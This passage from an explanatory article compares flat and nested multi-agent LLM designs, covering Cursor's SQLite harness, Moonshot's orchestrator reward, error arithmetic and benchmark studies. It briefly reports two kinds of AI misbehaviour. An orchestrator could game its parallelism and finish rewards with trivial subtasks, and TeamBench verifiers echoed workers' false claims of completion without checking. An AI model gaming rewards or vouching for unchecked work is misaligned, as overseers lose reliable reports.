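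After four hours, runs with the new harness had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and runs with the old one between 11% and 77%. Every run with the new harness later reached 100%. Both harnesses had planners above workers, so the experiment shows how much coordination matters within a nested design but doesn't compare nested designs with flat ones.

The old harness did worst with the model Grok 4.5. In its first two hours, that run produced 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the new harness did. Most of this work seems to have been wasted, because the run also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents change the same code in incompatible ways. The new harness's run had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Under the old harness, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file, and the project ended up with three packages for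 SQL, the database's query language. Planners on different branches had evidently solved the same problem independently. The browser's 1,000 commits an hour are therefore poor evidence of how much useful work its agents did.

Several of Cursor's changes gave agents more information about work outside their own branch:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decide the same question.
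- Agents record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks the reference.
- A worker may change core code outside its task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Agents whose own code then fails to build find the comment and adapt.
- Every agent starts with the index of a shared folder of notes, which the agents maintain within a limit on length.

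The new harness also has reviewers that look at different evidence. One might read a worker's full record, another only its output and another only the code. A neutral agent now resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. This partly reverses the decision to leave conflicts to the workers, but it avoids the old bottleneck because the neutral agent steps in only when there is a conflict. Cursor introduced all these changes together, so the results don't show which of them helped most.

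Cursor also varied which models did the planning and the work. The table gives the cost of each run with the new harness. Lin's post gives the lowest and highest totals, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports the other two from Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
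| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Almost all of the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive run came from the workers. They cost $9,373 with GPT-5.5 and $411 with Composer 2.5, Cursor's cheaper model, while the planners cost roughly $1,200 and $900. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most, so the price of the worker model affects the total cost most. Lin argues that a top model is needed at only a few points in a large task, such as the first division of the goal and the main design decisions, and that a cheaper model can follow detailed instructions after that.

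Using Fable 5, a more capable planner than Opus 4.8, didn't make the whole run cheaper. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token but used far fewer tokens, so its planning cost slightly less. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus. This may be because the shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out, though a single pair of runs can't establish that.

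These results have other limits. Cursor sells Composer and describes Grok 4.5 as its own model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cheaper models are good enough. SQLite's source code is public, and the models had probably seen it in training, even though they couldn't look it up during the test. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own but graded those runs only informally, so we can't tell whether the mixed teams produced worse work than those models did alone, or by how much.

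### Training a model to delegate

Anthropic and Cursor improved delegation by changing prompts and harnesses, but some models are much better at it than others. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a harness made by their company, Writer. Delegation to subagents was reliable enough to use only with the two strongest models, which scored 0.85 and 0.86.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator, an agent that delegates subtasks to other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found it to be the only public industrial case in its collection with explicitly disclosed reinforcement learning for the orchestrator. Moonshot gives the orchestrator two extra tools. One creates a subagent from a name and a system prompt, and the other assigns it a task. The orchestrator can assign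 many tasks at once, and each subagent returns a single message.

As with HiPER, it is hard to assign credit for the result, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did. Moonshot avoids the problem by training only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their messages as information from the environment, like search results. Moonshot begins with small subagents to save computation and switches to larger ones later.

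The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the whole system did the task. With this reward alone, the orchestrator can get stuck doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for starting subagents. The orchestrator could then earn reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. To discourage this, r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator might still earn both extra rewards by handing out trivial subtasks, but Moonshot gradually reduces their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result.

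Moonshot also limits the time a run can take, using a measure called critical steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage t the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. The total is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by subagent i. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts. Suppose the orchestrator for the checkout takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in all. If the orchestrator could split the longest job into two halves of 15 steps, the stage would have only 16. Adding five subagents that do nothing useful would save nothing.

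The training tasks include long documents, large batches of downloads and broad searches across many sources. They are hard for one agent to finish within the limits, so the orchestrator has a reason to divide them even though the prompts contain no instruction to do so. Both its accuracy and its use of parallel subagents increased during training.

The table compares the trained orchestrator and its subagents with Kimi K2.5 working alone.

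| Test | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, which involves collecting many items | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The BrowseComp gain looks much smaller against a better version of the single agent. When the harness discarded the history each time the context grew too long, a single agent scored 74.9%. Clearing the context therefore provided about four-fifths of the improvement without any subagents. The remaining 3.5-point difference is based on single runs, and the subagents probably did far more work, since each could make up to 100 tool calls. The table also doesn't include an untrained orchestrator, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of having subagents.

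Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents across 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 across 4,000 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach is trained.

The clearest benefit in Moonshot's results is speed. On WideSearch, the system with subagents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup increased with the target score. For a waiting user, that may justify the extra tokens even if the answer is only slightly better.

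## Why an extra level can help or hurt: the arithmetic

Delegation made Moonshot's system much faster, while in Cursor's SQLite runs the same models did far better or worse depending on how planners and workers coordinated. Simple calculations about search, errors, information and cost explain much of this. They leave out most of what an agent does, and their inputs are often guesses, but they show what must be true for another level to be worth adding.

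### Searching for a plan

Suppose an agent has b choices at every step and only one sequence of d steps reaches the goal. In the worst case, a flat search tries bᵈ sequences. With three choices and twelve steps, that is 3¹² = 531,441 sequences.

Now suppose the agent knows four subgoals, each three steps beyond the last. Reaching one takes at most 3³ = 27 attempts, so reaching all four takes 4 × 27 = 108. With k evenly spaced subgoals, the cost is

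k × b^(d/k)

Richard Korf gave the classic analysis of this saving in 1987. Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* later set out conditions under which a hierarchy makes the search grow linearly with the length of the solution instead of exponentially. If subgoals stay three steps apart, for example, doubling the task to 24 steps doubles the hierarchical search to 216 sequences, while the flat search grows to about 282 billion.

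The figure of 108 holds only if the agent is given the subgoals in the right order and can reach each one without disturbing the others. The order matters least, since trying all 24 possible orders would raise the total to at most 24 × 108 = 2,592. Interference can be worse. If the agent has to solve two of the four parts together, they form a six-step search, and the total is 3⁶ + 2 × 3³ = 783. If all four interfere, the total is back to 531,441.

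The subgoals also have to be achievable. Bacchus and Yang (1994), in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, worked out what happens when some are not. Their planner starts with an abstract plan and adds detail one level at a time. Each plan has B possible versions at the next level down, and p is the probability that a plan can be carried out there. If p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack and keeps the full saving.

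If p is lower, the planner may work on a plan for several levels before finding out that it cannot work. Each such plan leads, on average, to pB more plans that the planner has to examine at the next level. These plans soon run out if pB is below 1, but if pB is above 1 and p is below 1, they multiply, and over n levels the search grows by a factor of roughly (pB)ⁿ⁻¹. With four versions of each plan and a 50% chance that any one works, pB is 2, so the factor is 16 for five levels and 512 for ten.

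The worst case is therefore a hierarchy whose plans fail often but not immediately. Bacchus and Yang expected most unreliable hierarchies to be like this, because B is usually large. In their experiments with two planning programs, abstraction saved effort only when most of the abstract plans could be carried out, and it sometimes slowed the search. They also found that failing near the top is usually better than failing near the bottom. A checkout planner should therefore find out whether the tax and fraud services can respond within 40 ms before it starts workers on the details.

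A language model picks actions that seem likely to work instead of trying every sequence, so 531,441 is not an estimate of how many it would need. The formulas matter most when an agent has to explore, as in the household searches that ReAcTree handled well. They also fit the TextCraft experiments, where wrong subgoals did far more harm than vague ones.

### Errors and checks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, a flat agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

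Dividing the task into ten subtasks of ten steps doesn't change this by itself. Each subtask succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, and 0.904¹⁰ is 0.366 again. But the agents can now check each subtask before going on. Let e be the chance that a subtask fails, here 0.0956, and let q be the share of failures that a verifier catches. Assume that the verifier never rejects good work and that an agent retries once, with the same chance of success as before. The chance that the subtask is still wrong afterwards is

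f = e(1 − q) + e × q × e

The first term covers failures that the verifier misses, and the second covers failures that it catches but the retry repeats. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses this formula to analyze when several agents do better than one. The formula gives the middle rows of the table.

| Design | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
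| Ten subtasks, perfect verifier (q = 1) | f = 0.0956² = 0.0091; (1 − f)¹⁰ | 91% |
| Verifier passes 87% of failures (q = 0.13) | f = 0.0832 + 0.0012 = 0.0844; (1 − f)¹⁰ | 41% |
| The same, with ten handoffs that each keep what is needed 97% of the time | 0.414 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.414 × 0.737 | 31% |

The inputs are illustrative, although one experiment measured an approval rate of 87% for failed work. For the nested design to match the flat one with these handoffs, the verifier would have to catch at least 32% of failures. Adding two middle planners between the top planner and the ten workers would raise the number of handoffs from ten to twelve and lower success from 31% to 29%, unless the middle planners also caught some errors.

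The 91% comes from checking, which doesn't require nesting. A flat agent that ran the same perfect test every ten steps would also reach 91%, and it would have no handoffs where information could be lost. With lossy handoffs, the nested design reaches only 67% even with a perfect verifier.

Nesting could still improve the checks if a verifier with a fresh context window catches errors that the original agent would overlook. Anchan and Sen consider this plausible but untested. However, a separate verifier does not always check independently. In *TeamBench* (2026), some verifiers repeated the worker's claim that it had finished without comparing the work with the requirements.

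The retry may also be less useful than the formula assumes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 56 of them the fault was in a plan or policy, so an agent restored to an earlier state would have repeated it. If half of all retries fail because the instructions are wrong, success with a perfect verifier falls from 91% to (1 − 0.0956 × 0.5)¹⁰, or 61%. When the instructions are wrong, the task has to go back to the planner, because another attempt by the worker won't help.

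### Are errors independent?

Every figure in the table assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, but for real agents it often does. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

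This clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the average error rate suggests. If the software figures held throughout a run and each step's chance of error depended only on the step before, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If errors were equally likely at every step, that rate would leave 0.952¹⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of 100-step runs free of mistakes. With clustering, about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%, would be free of mistakes. But the runs that do go wrong would contain many more errors, so catching the first one is especially useful.

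An agent's success rate on whole tasks can be higher or lower than predicted by treating each step as independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from more lenient grading, since a chain doesn't have to pass every intermediate check again. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, although its results on short ones predicted 33.0%.

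The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long runs tend to go either well or very badly. The 37% figure is therefore best for comparing designs, and developers who want a forecast should measure whole runs.

Under the same assumption, small improvements in step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent with step accuracy p succeeds with probability at least s on tasks of up to ln s / ln p steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument, but it also finds that accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes.

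### Voting on every step

If checking is what makes division pay, the extreme version is to check every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Each agent made one move. Several agents proposed the same move independently, and the program accepted an answer once it was v votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all s steps right is

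[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ]⁻ˢ

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes gives a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini, which was accurate enough for a lead of three, completed the puzzle without an error.

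Voting fails if the agents make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted. This reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every agent received the complete position of the disks and a working strategy, so the handoffs lost almost no information and no agent had to plan. The program could also compare answers exactly. By contrast, two agents asked to speed up the checkout would probably write different code, and counting votes wouldn't show which version was better.

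### What a summary can hold

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, limits what a handoff can achieve. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in one agent's context, and M a message written from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because M depends on Y only through C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary M cannot hold more information about the task than its source C. Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this to agents with a short proof in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. An agent that has C can write M and then do whatever the recipient of M would have done, so the best possible decision based on C is at least as good as the best one based on M. Tran and Kiela also compared single-agent and multi-agent systems at equal budgets, and the results mostly favoured the single agent.

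The inequality covers only what the message takes from C, so a subagent can still tell the main agent something new by reading the database's query log, though a flat agent could have read the same log. The proof also assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context. If a long history makes the model overlook things, it may be able to use less information from that history than a good summary contains. Splitting a task can therefore help only through better use of context, parallel work or better checking.

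Anchan and Sen turn the first of these into a calculation. They measure failure as a loss, −ln(success probability), so that losses at successive steps add up. Suppose each step adds a tokens to the context, each token in the context raises the loss per step by λ, a summary has s tokens, and each handoff costs a loss of h. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, division wins on tasks longer than

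2(h + λs) / (λa)

steps. With their illustrative values of h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and a = 400, this is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so division starts to win at 22 steps. Handing off after every step is wasteful, though. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λa), which here is √20, or four to five. If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, λ is zero and the single agent is never worse.

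They tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on ledgers in which some transactions referred back to earlier ones. A single agent got under 3% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong above 36,000. In the divided version, a new agent took over after every five transactions, with a short note from the previous agent. The table shows how often each version got the final balance exactly right.

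| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen had predicted from separate measurements of the context effect and the handoffs that division would do better at all three lengths. They estimated the crossover at about ten transactions, but the uncertainty range was 6 to 27 and they tested no ledgers shorter than 20. Stronger models may lose much less accuracy as the context grows.

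The effect also depends on what counts as a failure. When the researchers put irrelevant text before arithmetic problems, the same model's answers were about as accurate at 63,000 tokens as at 100, but it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of responses, compared with none in the short context.

The agents in the ledger test formed a chain with no planner above them. As Anchan and Sen point out, one agent that cleared its own context and kept a note would get the same benefit. A single agent could also get most of Kimi K2.5's improvement on BrowseComp this way.

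### Tokens and waiting time

To see how cost grows with depth, suppose every planner starts w agents and there are D levels of agents below the main one. The number of added agents is

N = w + w² + … + wᴰ

Let W be the tokens that the work itself needs, and let o be the extra tokens for each added agent, including its starting prompt, its background reading and its handoffs. Let S be the time one agent would need for the whole job, and c the time each level adds for dividing the work and combining the results. If the work divides evenly and all the workers run at once,

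tokens = W + N × o

waiting time = D × c + S / wᴰ

The table uses w = 3, W = 600,000 tokens, o = 20,000 tokens, S = 60 minutes and c = 5 minutes. These values are also illustrative.

| Levels below the main agent | Added agents | Tokens | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600,000 | 60 min |
| 1 | 3 | 660,000 | 25 min |
| 2 | 12 | 840,000 | 16.7 min |
| 3 | 39 | 1,380,000 | 17.2 min |

The first level saves 35 minutes for 10% more tokens. The third makes the job slightly slower and adds 540,000 tokens. Another level shortens the wait only if

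(S / wᴰ) × (1 − 1/w) > c

so its value falls quickly as the pieces get smaller.

Real work rarely divides evenly, so *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum of the subtask times with the slowest worker's time plus two overheads. These are re-exploration, in which workers rediscover what the planner already knew, and alignment, the effort of making their results fit together. If the three checkout branches take 20, 15 and 10 minutes, one agent needs 45 minutes. Parallel workers need 20 minutes plus the overheads, so they are faster only if the overheads total less than 25 minutes.

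SquidAgent makes this comparison before each group of subtasks. It estimates work in output tokens because language models are poor at predicting how long they will take and tend to give the time a human would need. It also starts each worker with a copy of the planner's conversation, so workers have less to re-explore but lose the short context that helped in the ledger test. Across nine tasks, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code.

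Some work can't run in parallel at all. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share x of the work can be divided among n agents, the speedup is at most

1 / ((1 − x) + x/n)

If x is 80%, five agents are at most 2.8 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of agents stayed well below this limit even on highly parallel tasks, and gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps depended on one another.

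Dividing a task among agents can also save tokens, because an agent rereads its whole context at every step. If one agent takes L steps that each add a tokens, it reads about aL²/2 tokens in total. If m agents take equal shares in turn, they read about aL²/(2m), plus their starting prompts and notes. In the ledger test, each transaction added 398 tokens, so the formula gives 398 × 100² / 2, or 2.0 million, for a single agent with 100 transactions. Anchan and Sen measured the same total for the single agent and 0.2 million for the divided version. The saving in money is usually smaller, since providers charge less for text they have already processed.

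### When another level pays

The calculations about errors and information combine into one comparison. Measured as losses, another level makes success more likely if

A + V > N × h

where A is what shorter contexts save, V is what the new checks save beyond any that the flat agent could run itself, N is the number of added handoffs and h is the loss at each. In the 31% example, V is ln(0.414/0.366) = 0.12 and A is zero, while ten handoffs cost 10 × 0.030 = 0.30. The nested design loses, but not by much. If shorter contexts cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.8%, it would break even despite the weak verifier.

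The new subgoals must also be usually achievable and largely independent, or revising the plan will use up whatever the extra level saved. If the purpose is speed, the subgoals must also be able to run in parallel and take long enough to justify the time spent dividing the task and combining the results.

The first division of the checkout could meet these conditions. The three branches can run in parallel if they involve different files, and the full benchmark can catch a bad combination. A separate planner for the database branch is harder to justify. One worker can't choose an index until another has found the slow queries, so running them in parallel gains nothing, and the extra handoffs could lose the measurements needed to choose the index.

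## Controlled comparisons of flat and nested designs

To test whether dividing a task improves results, an experimenter has to give one agent and several agents the same model, tools and budget. Neither Anthropic's research system nor Cursor's browser project did this. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to doing so, and their results vary widely. An orchestrator with subagents raised success from 35% to 63% on one benchmark and cut it from 57% to 28% on another.

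### What counts as an equal budget

A budget can be a number of model calls, tokens, dollars or minutes, and the choice can determine which design performs better. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a pilot in which a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each member of a team needs its own copy of the rules and background, so under an equal limit on total tokens, a team uses much of its budget on rereading. Yang and Shi count only written tokens, including hidden reasoning, which favors the team because the extra reading doesn't count against its budget.

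Agents with the same token limit can also use different amounts. Tran and Kiela set the same cap for one agent and for teams on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. With a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 217 and 286 tokens on average when it worked alone, and about twice as many, between 483 and 565, as a team working in sequence.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

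Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison. The current version covers 260 configurations, each of which combines a model, a benchmark and one of five designs:

- One agent.
- Independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them.
- Equal agents that debate until they agree.
- An orchestrator that divides the task among subagents and combines their results.
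- A hybrid, in which the orchestrator's subagents can also talk to one another.

Independent and debating agents are flat designs because no planner directs them. The comparison covered nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design used the same prompts and tools. The table shows average success on five of the six benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Equal agents in debate | Orchestrator with subagents |
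|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 35% | 61% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 32% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 63% | 66% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| PlanCraft: crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 33% | 28% |

On the sixth, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered success from 34% to 28%.

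The transcripts help explain the extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator split the task among three agents. One researched a recipe that any of them could look up instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only the third did useful work. In Finance Agent, a single agent searched for news and company filings one after another and made little progress on either. A team could assign regulation and news, filings, and operations to different agents because none had to wait for another's findings.

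Central coordination helped most on Finance Agent, one of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks, but most of the gain there didn't depend on an orchestrator. Debating agents came within about two percentage points of the orchestrated team, and independent agents, which never communicate, did 57% better than one agent. Averaged across all six benchmarks, one agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, debating agents 47.7%, orchestrated agents 46.3%, hybrids 45.2% and independent agents 37.0%.

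Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on token counts in the transcripts. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, and orchestrated agents failed about as many as the single agent.

In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within teams. In all three model families, teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator. This seems to contradict Cursor's experience, in which a strong planner could direct cheap workers. The results may differ because a subagent searching the web has to judge what it finds, while Cursor's workers had detailed instructions to follow.

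The budgets in this study were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and reported the same average number of reasoning tokens for every design. But orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Since the two designs had nearly the same success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench each had only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of those results is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

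### Equal thinking on multi-step questions

In Tran and Kiela's experiments, each team of agents split one thinking budget among its members. The teams answered questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets that require several facts in sequence. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and none used tools. The table gives average accuracy at three of the six budgets tested.

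| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planner, then steps in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Planner, then subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Separate attempts, then a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because the models produced hardly any useful reasoning with so few tokens and Gemini's budgets are only approximate. From 500 tokens upward, a single agent had the highest average. With 10,000 tokens, the teams whose members all worked on the whole question came within a point of the single agent, while the two teams with a planner that divided the question stayed roughly three to four points behind. More thinking made up for the disadvantage of running several agents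 but not for that of splitting the question.

The sequential team sometimes lost correct answers it had already found. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which probably helped it on the 72 questions and distracted it on many of the 124.

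A common argument for dividing work among agents is that a single agent gets lost in a long context. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received on MuSiQue, at a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential team. The gap narrowed at 50%, and the team was clearly better at 70%. Replacing tokens with a blank symbol had a similar but weaker effect. When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

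Of these tests, adding irrelevant sentences is probably the closest to an agent's real history, which contains a lot of intact text that no longer matters. Few agents work from a record in which 70% of the words are random. The experiment therefore confirms that a single agent can lose its advantage, but doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use. The inputs were also far shorter than the histories of long-running agents, such as the ledgers of more than 36,000 tokens on which a small model did so badly alone.

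In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used MuSiQue and found a large advantage for hierarchy. OrgAgent is organized like a company. Three managers plan the work, a drafter writes an answer with help from a reviewer and sometimes a specialist, and a final layer puts the answer into the required form. In the flat version, the same roles work as peers. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's scores out of 100 and its average tokens per question.

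| Benchmark | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.0 (2,687 tokens) | 48.4 (25,209) | 57.6 (12,046) |
| MuSR, reasoning about long stories | 50.7 (1,328) | 69.0 (12,700) | 59.5 (5,994) |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 26.6 (425) | 31.1 (13,021) | 63.1 (3,318) |

Across three models and three benchmarks, the hierarchy beat the single agent in all nine comparisons and the flat team in seven. It used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team. This is good evidence that agents can work better under a fixed chain of command than as equals. It is also consistent with what Cursor saw when it gave up on equal agents.

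The comparison with a single agent is much weaker, because the hierarchy used between 4 and 22 times as many tokens. On MuSiQue it used four to five times as many, which could explain much of the disagreement with Tran and Kiela. The two studies also use different grading methods. OrgAgent's MuSiQue and SQuAD scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer written as a full sentence scores poorly. The single agent never declined any of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, while OrgAgent declined 19% to 37% of them, depending on the model. Giving the single agent clearer instructions about answer length and when to decline might have closed part of the gap.

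### Models that answer without looking

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,514 tasks. Each task was a question whose evidence was in some mix of files, databases, documents and web pages. In the flat design, a single agent could run code, query databases and search, and was prompted to compute values from the data. In the nested design, a planner without tools divided the question among specialists, each with its own context window, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back.

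Sourati and colleagues sorted the seven models by how they behaved when working alone. The effect of orchestration depended heavily on that behaviour.

| Models | Behaviour alone | Change in accuracy | Cost with orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Check the data, then answer | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without using any tool | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
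| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Search, but often give up or repeat themselves | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

Without orchestration, GPT-5.5 scored 21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25%. Orchestration raised GPT-5.5's score by about 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. GPT-5.5 had failed mostly because it didn't look at the data, and a planner that required evidence from specialists corrected this. Gemini already looked at the data without a planner. With orchestration, the models that tend to give up made 39 more calls per task, but they didn't reach any new kinds of source.

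An orchestrated run of GPT-5.5 made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as the single agent, so the extra calls might explain the gain. Sourati and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks with two more versions of the single agent. In one, the harness rejected any answer the agent gave before using a tool. In the other, it also rejected every answer until the agent had made as many calls as the orchestrated system had on the same task.

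| Benchmark | One agent | Must act before answering | Must also match the calls | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HybridDeepResearch | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

Forcing the agent to act or to spend the calls closed at most 37% of the gap. In the transcripts, the agent typically ran one action and then repeated an answer until the harness let it stop. In 50% to 86% of runs, that answer was the one it had given before running the action. On HybridDeepResearch, the forced agent searched the web in 5% of runs, compared with 98% for the orchestrated system.

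This is the clearest evidence that the benefit of a nested design can come from more than a larger budget, but it covers only one model. The single agent matched the nested design in number of calls but not in dollars, costing 33% to 62% as much. A better prompt or harness might have made it investigate without a planner. GPT-5.5 works through long programming tasks in Codex, so the harness in this experiment may be partly why it tended to answer immediately.

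Turning on reasoning was a simpler remedy that worked for GPT-5.4, which doesn't reason before answering by default. At a medium reasoning setting, the single agent's score rose from 37% to 72% on KramaBench and from 8% to 43% on HybridDeepResearch. Without reasoning, the model's best scores with any combination of orchestration and the two other techniques tested were 63% and 23%. Reasoning cost about as much as orchestration. For GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, a higher reasoning setting made little difference.

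### Why careful models got worse

Orchestration fixed no obvious weakness in the models that already checked the data. It corrected wrong answers worth 6.4 points but made correct answers worth 11.4 points wrong. These models usually reached every source they needed with or without orchestration. Their scores fell by 6 to 12 points on tasks that chained a database with documents and web searches, but did not fall on tasks that used only files or a single database.

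The verifier approved 87% of these models' wrong answers, which is the source of the 13% catch rate in the earlier arithmetic. If the 87% counts only answers that were still wrong at the end, it leaves out errors that the verifier caught and a specialist then fixed, so the true catch rate could be higher than 13%. The figure also doesn't include how often the verifier approved correct answers, so it can't show how well the verifier distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

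Approval also seems to have made the Claude models more confident. With orchestration, the rate at which they flagged uncertainty fell by 35 percentage points for Opus and 29 for Sonnet. On ambiguous questions, careful models stated a necessary assumption in only 8% of runs, down from 23%. Without that statement, a user may not realise that the question had more than one reading.

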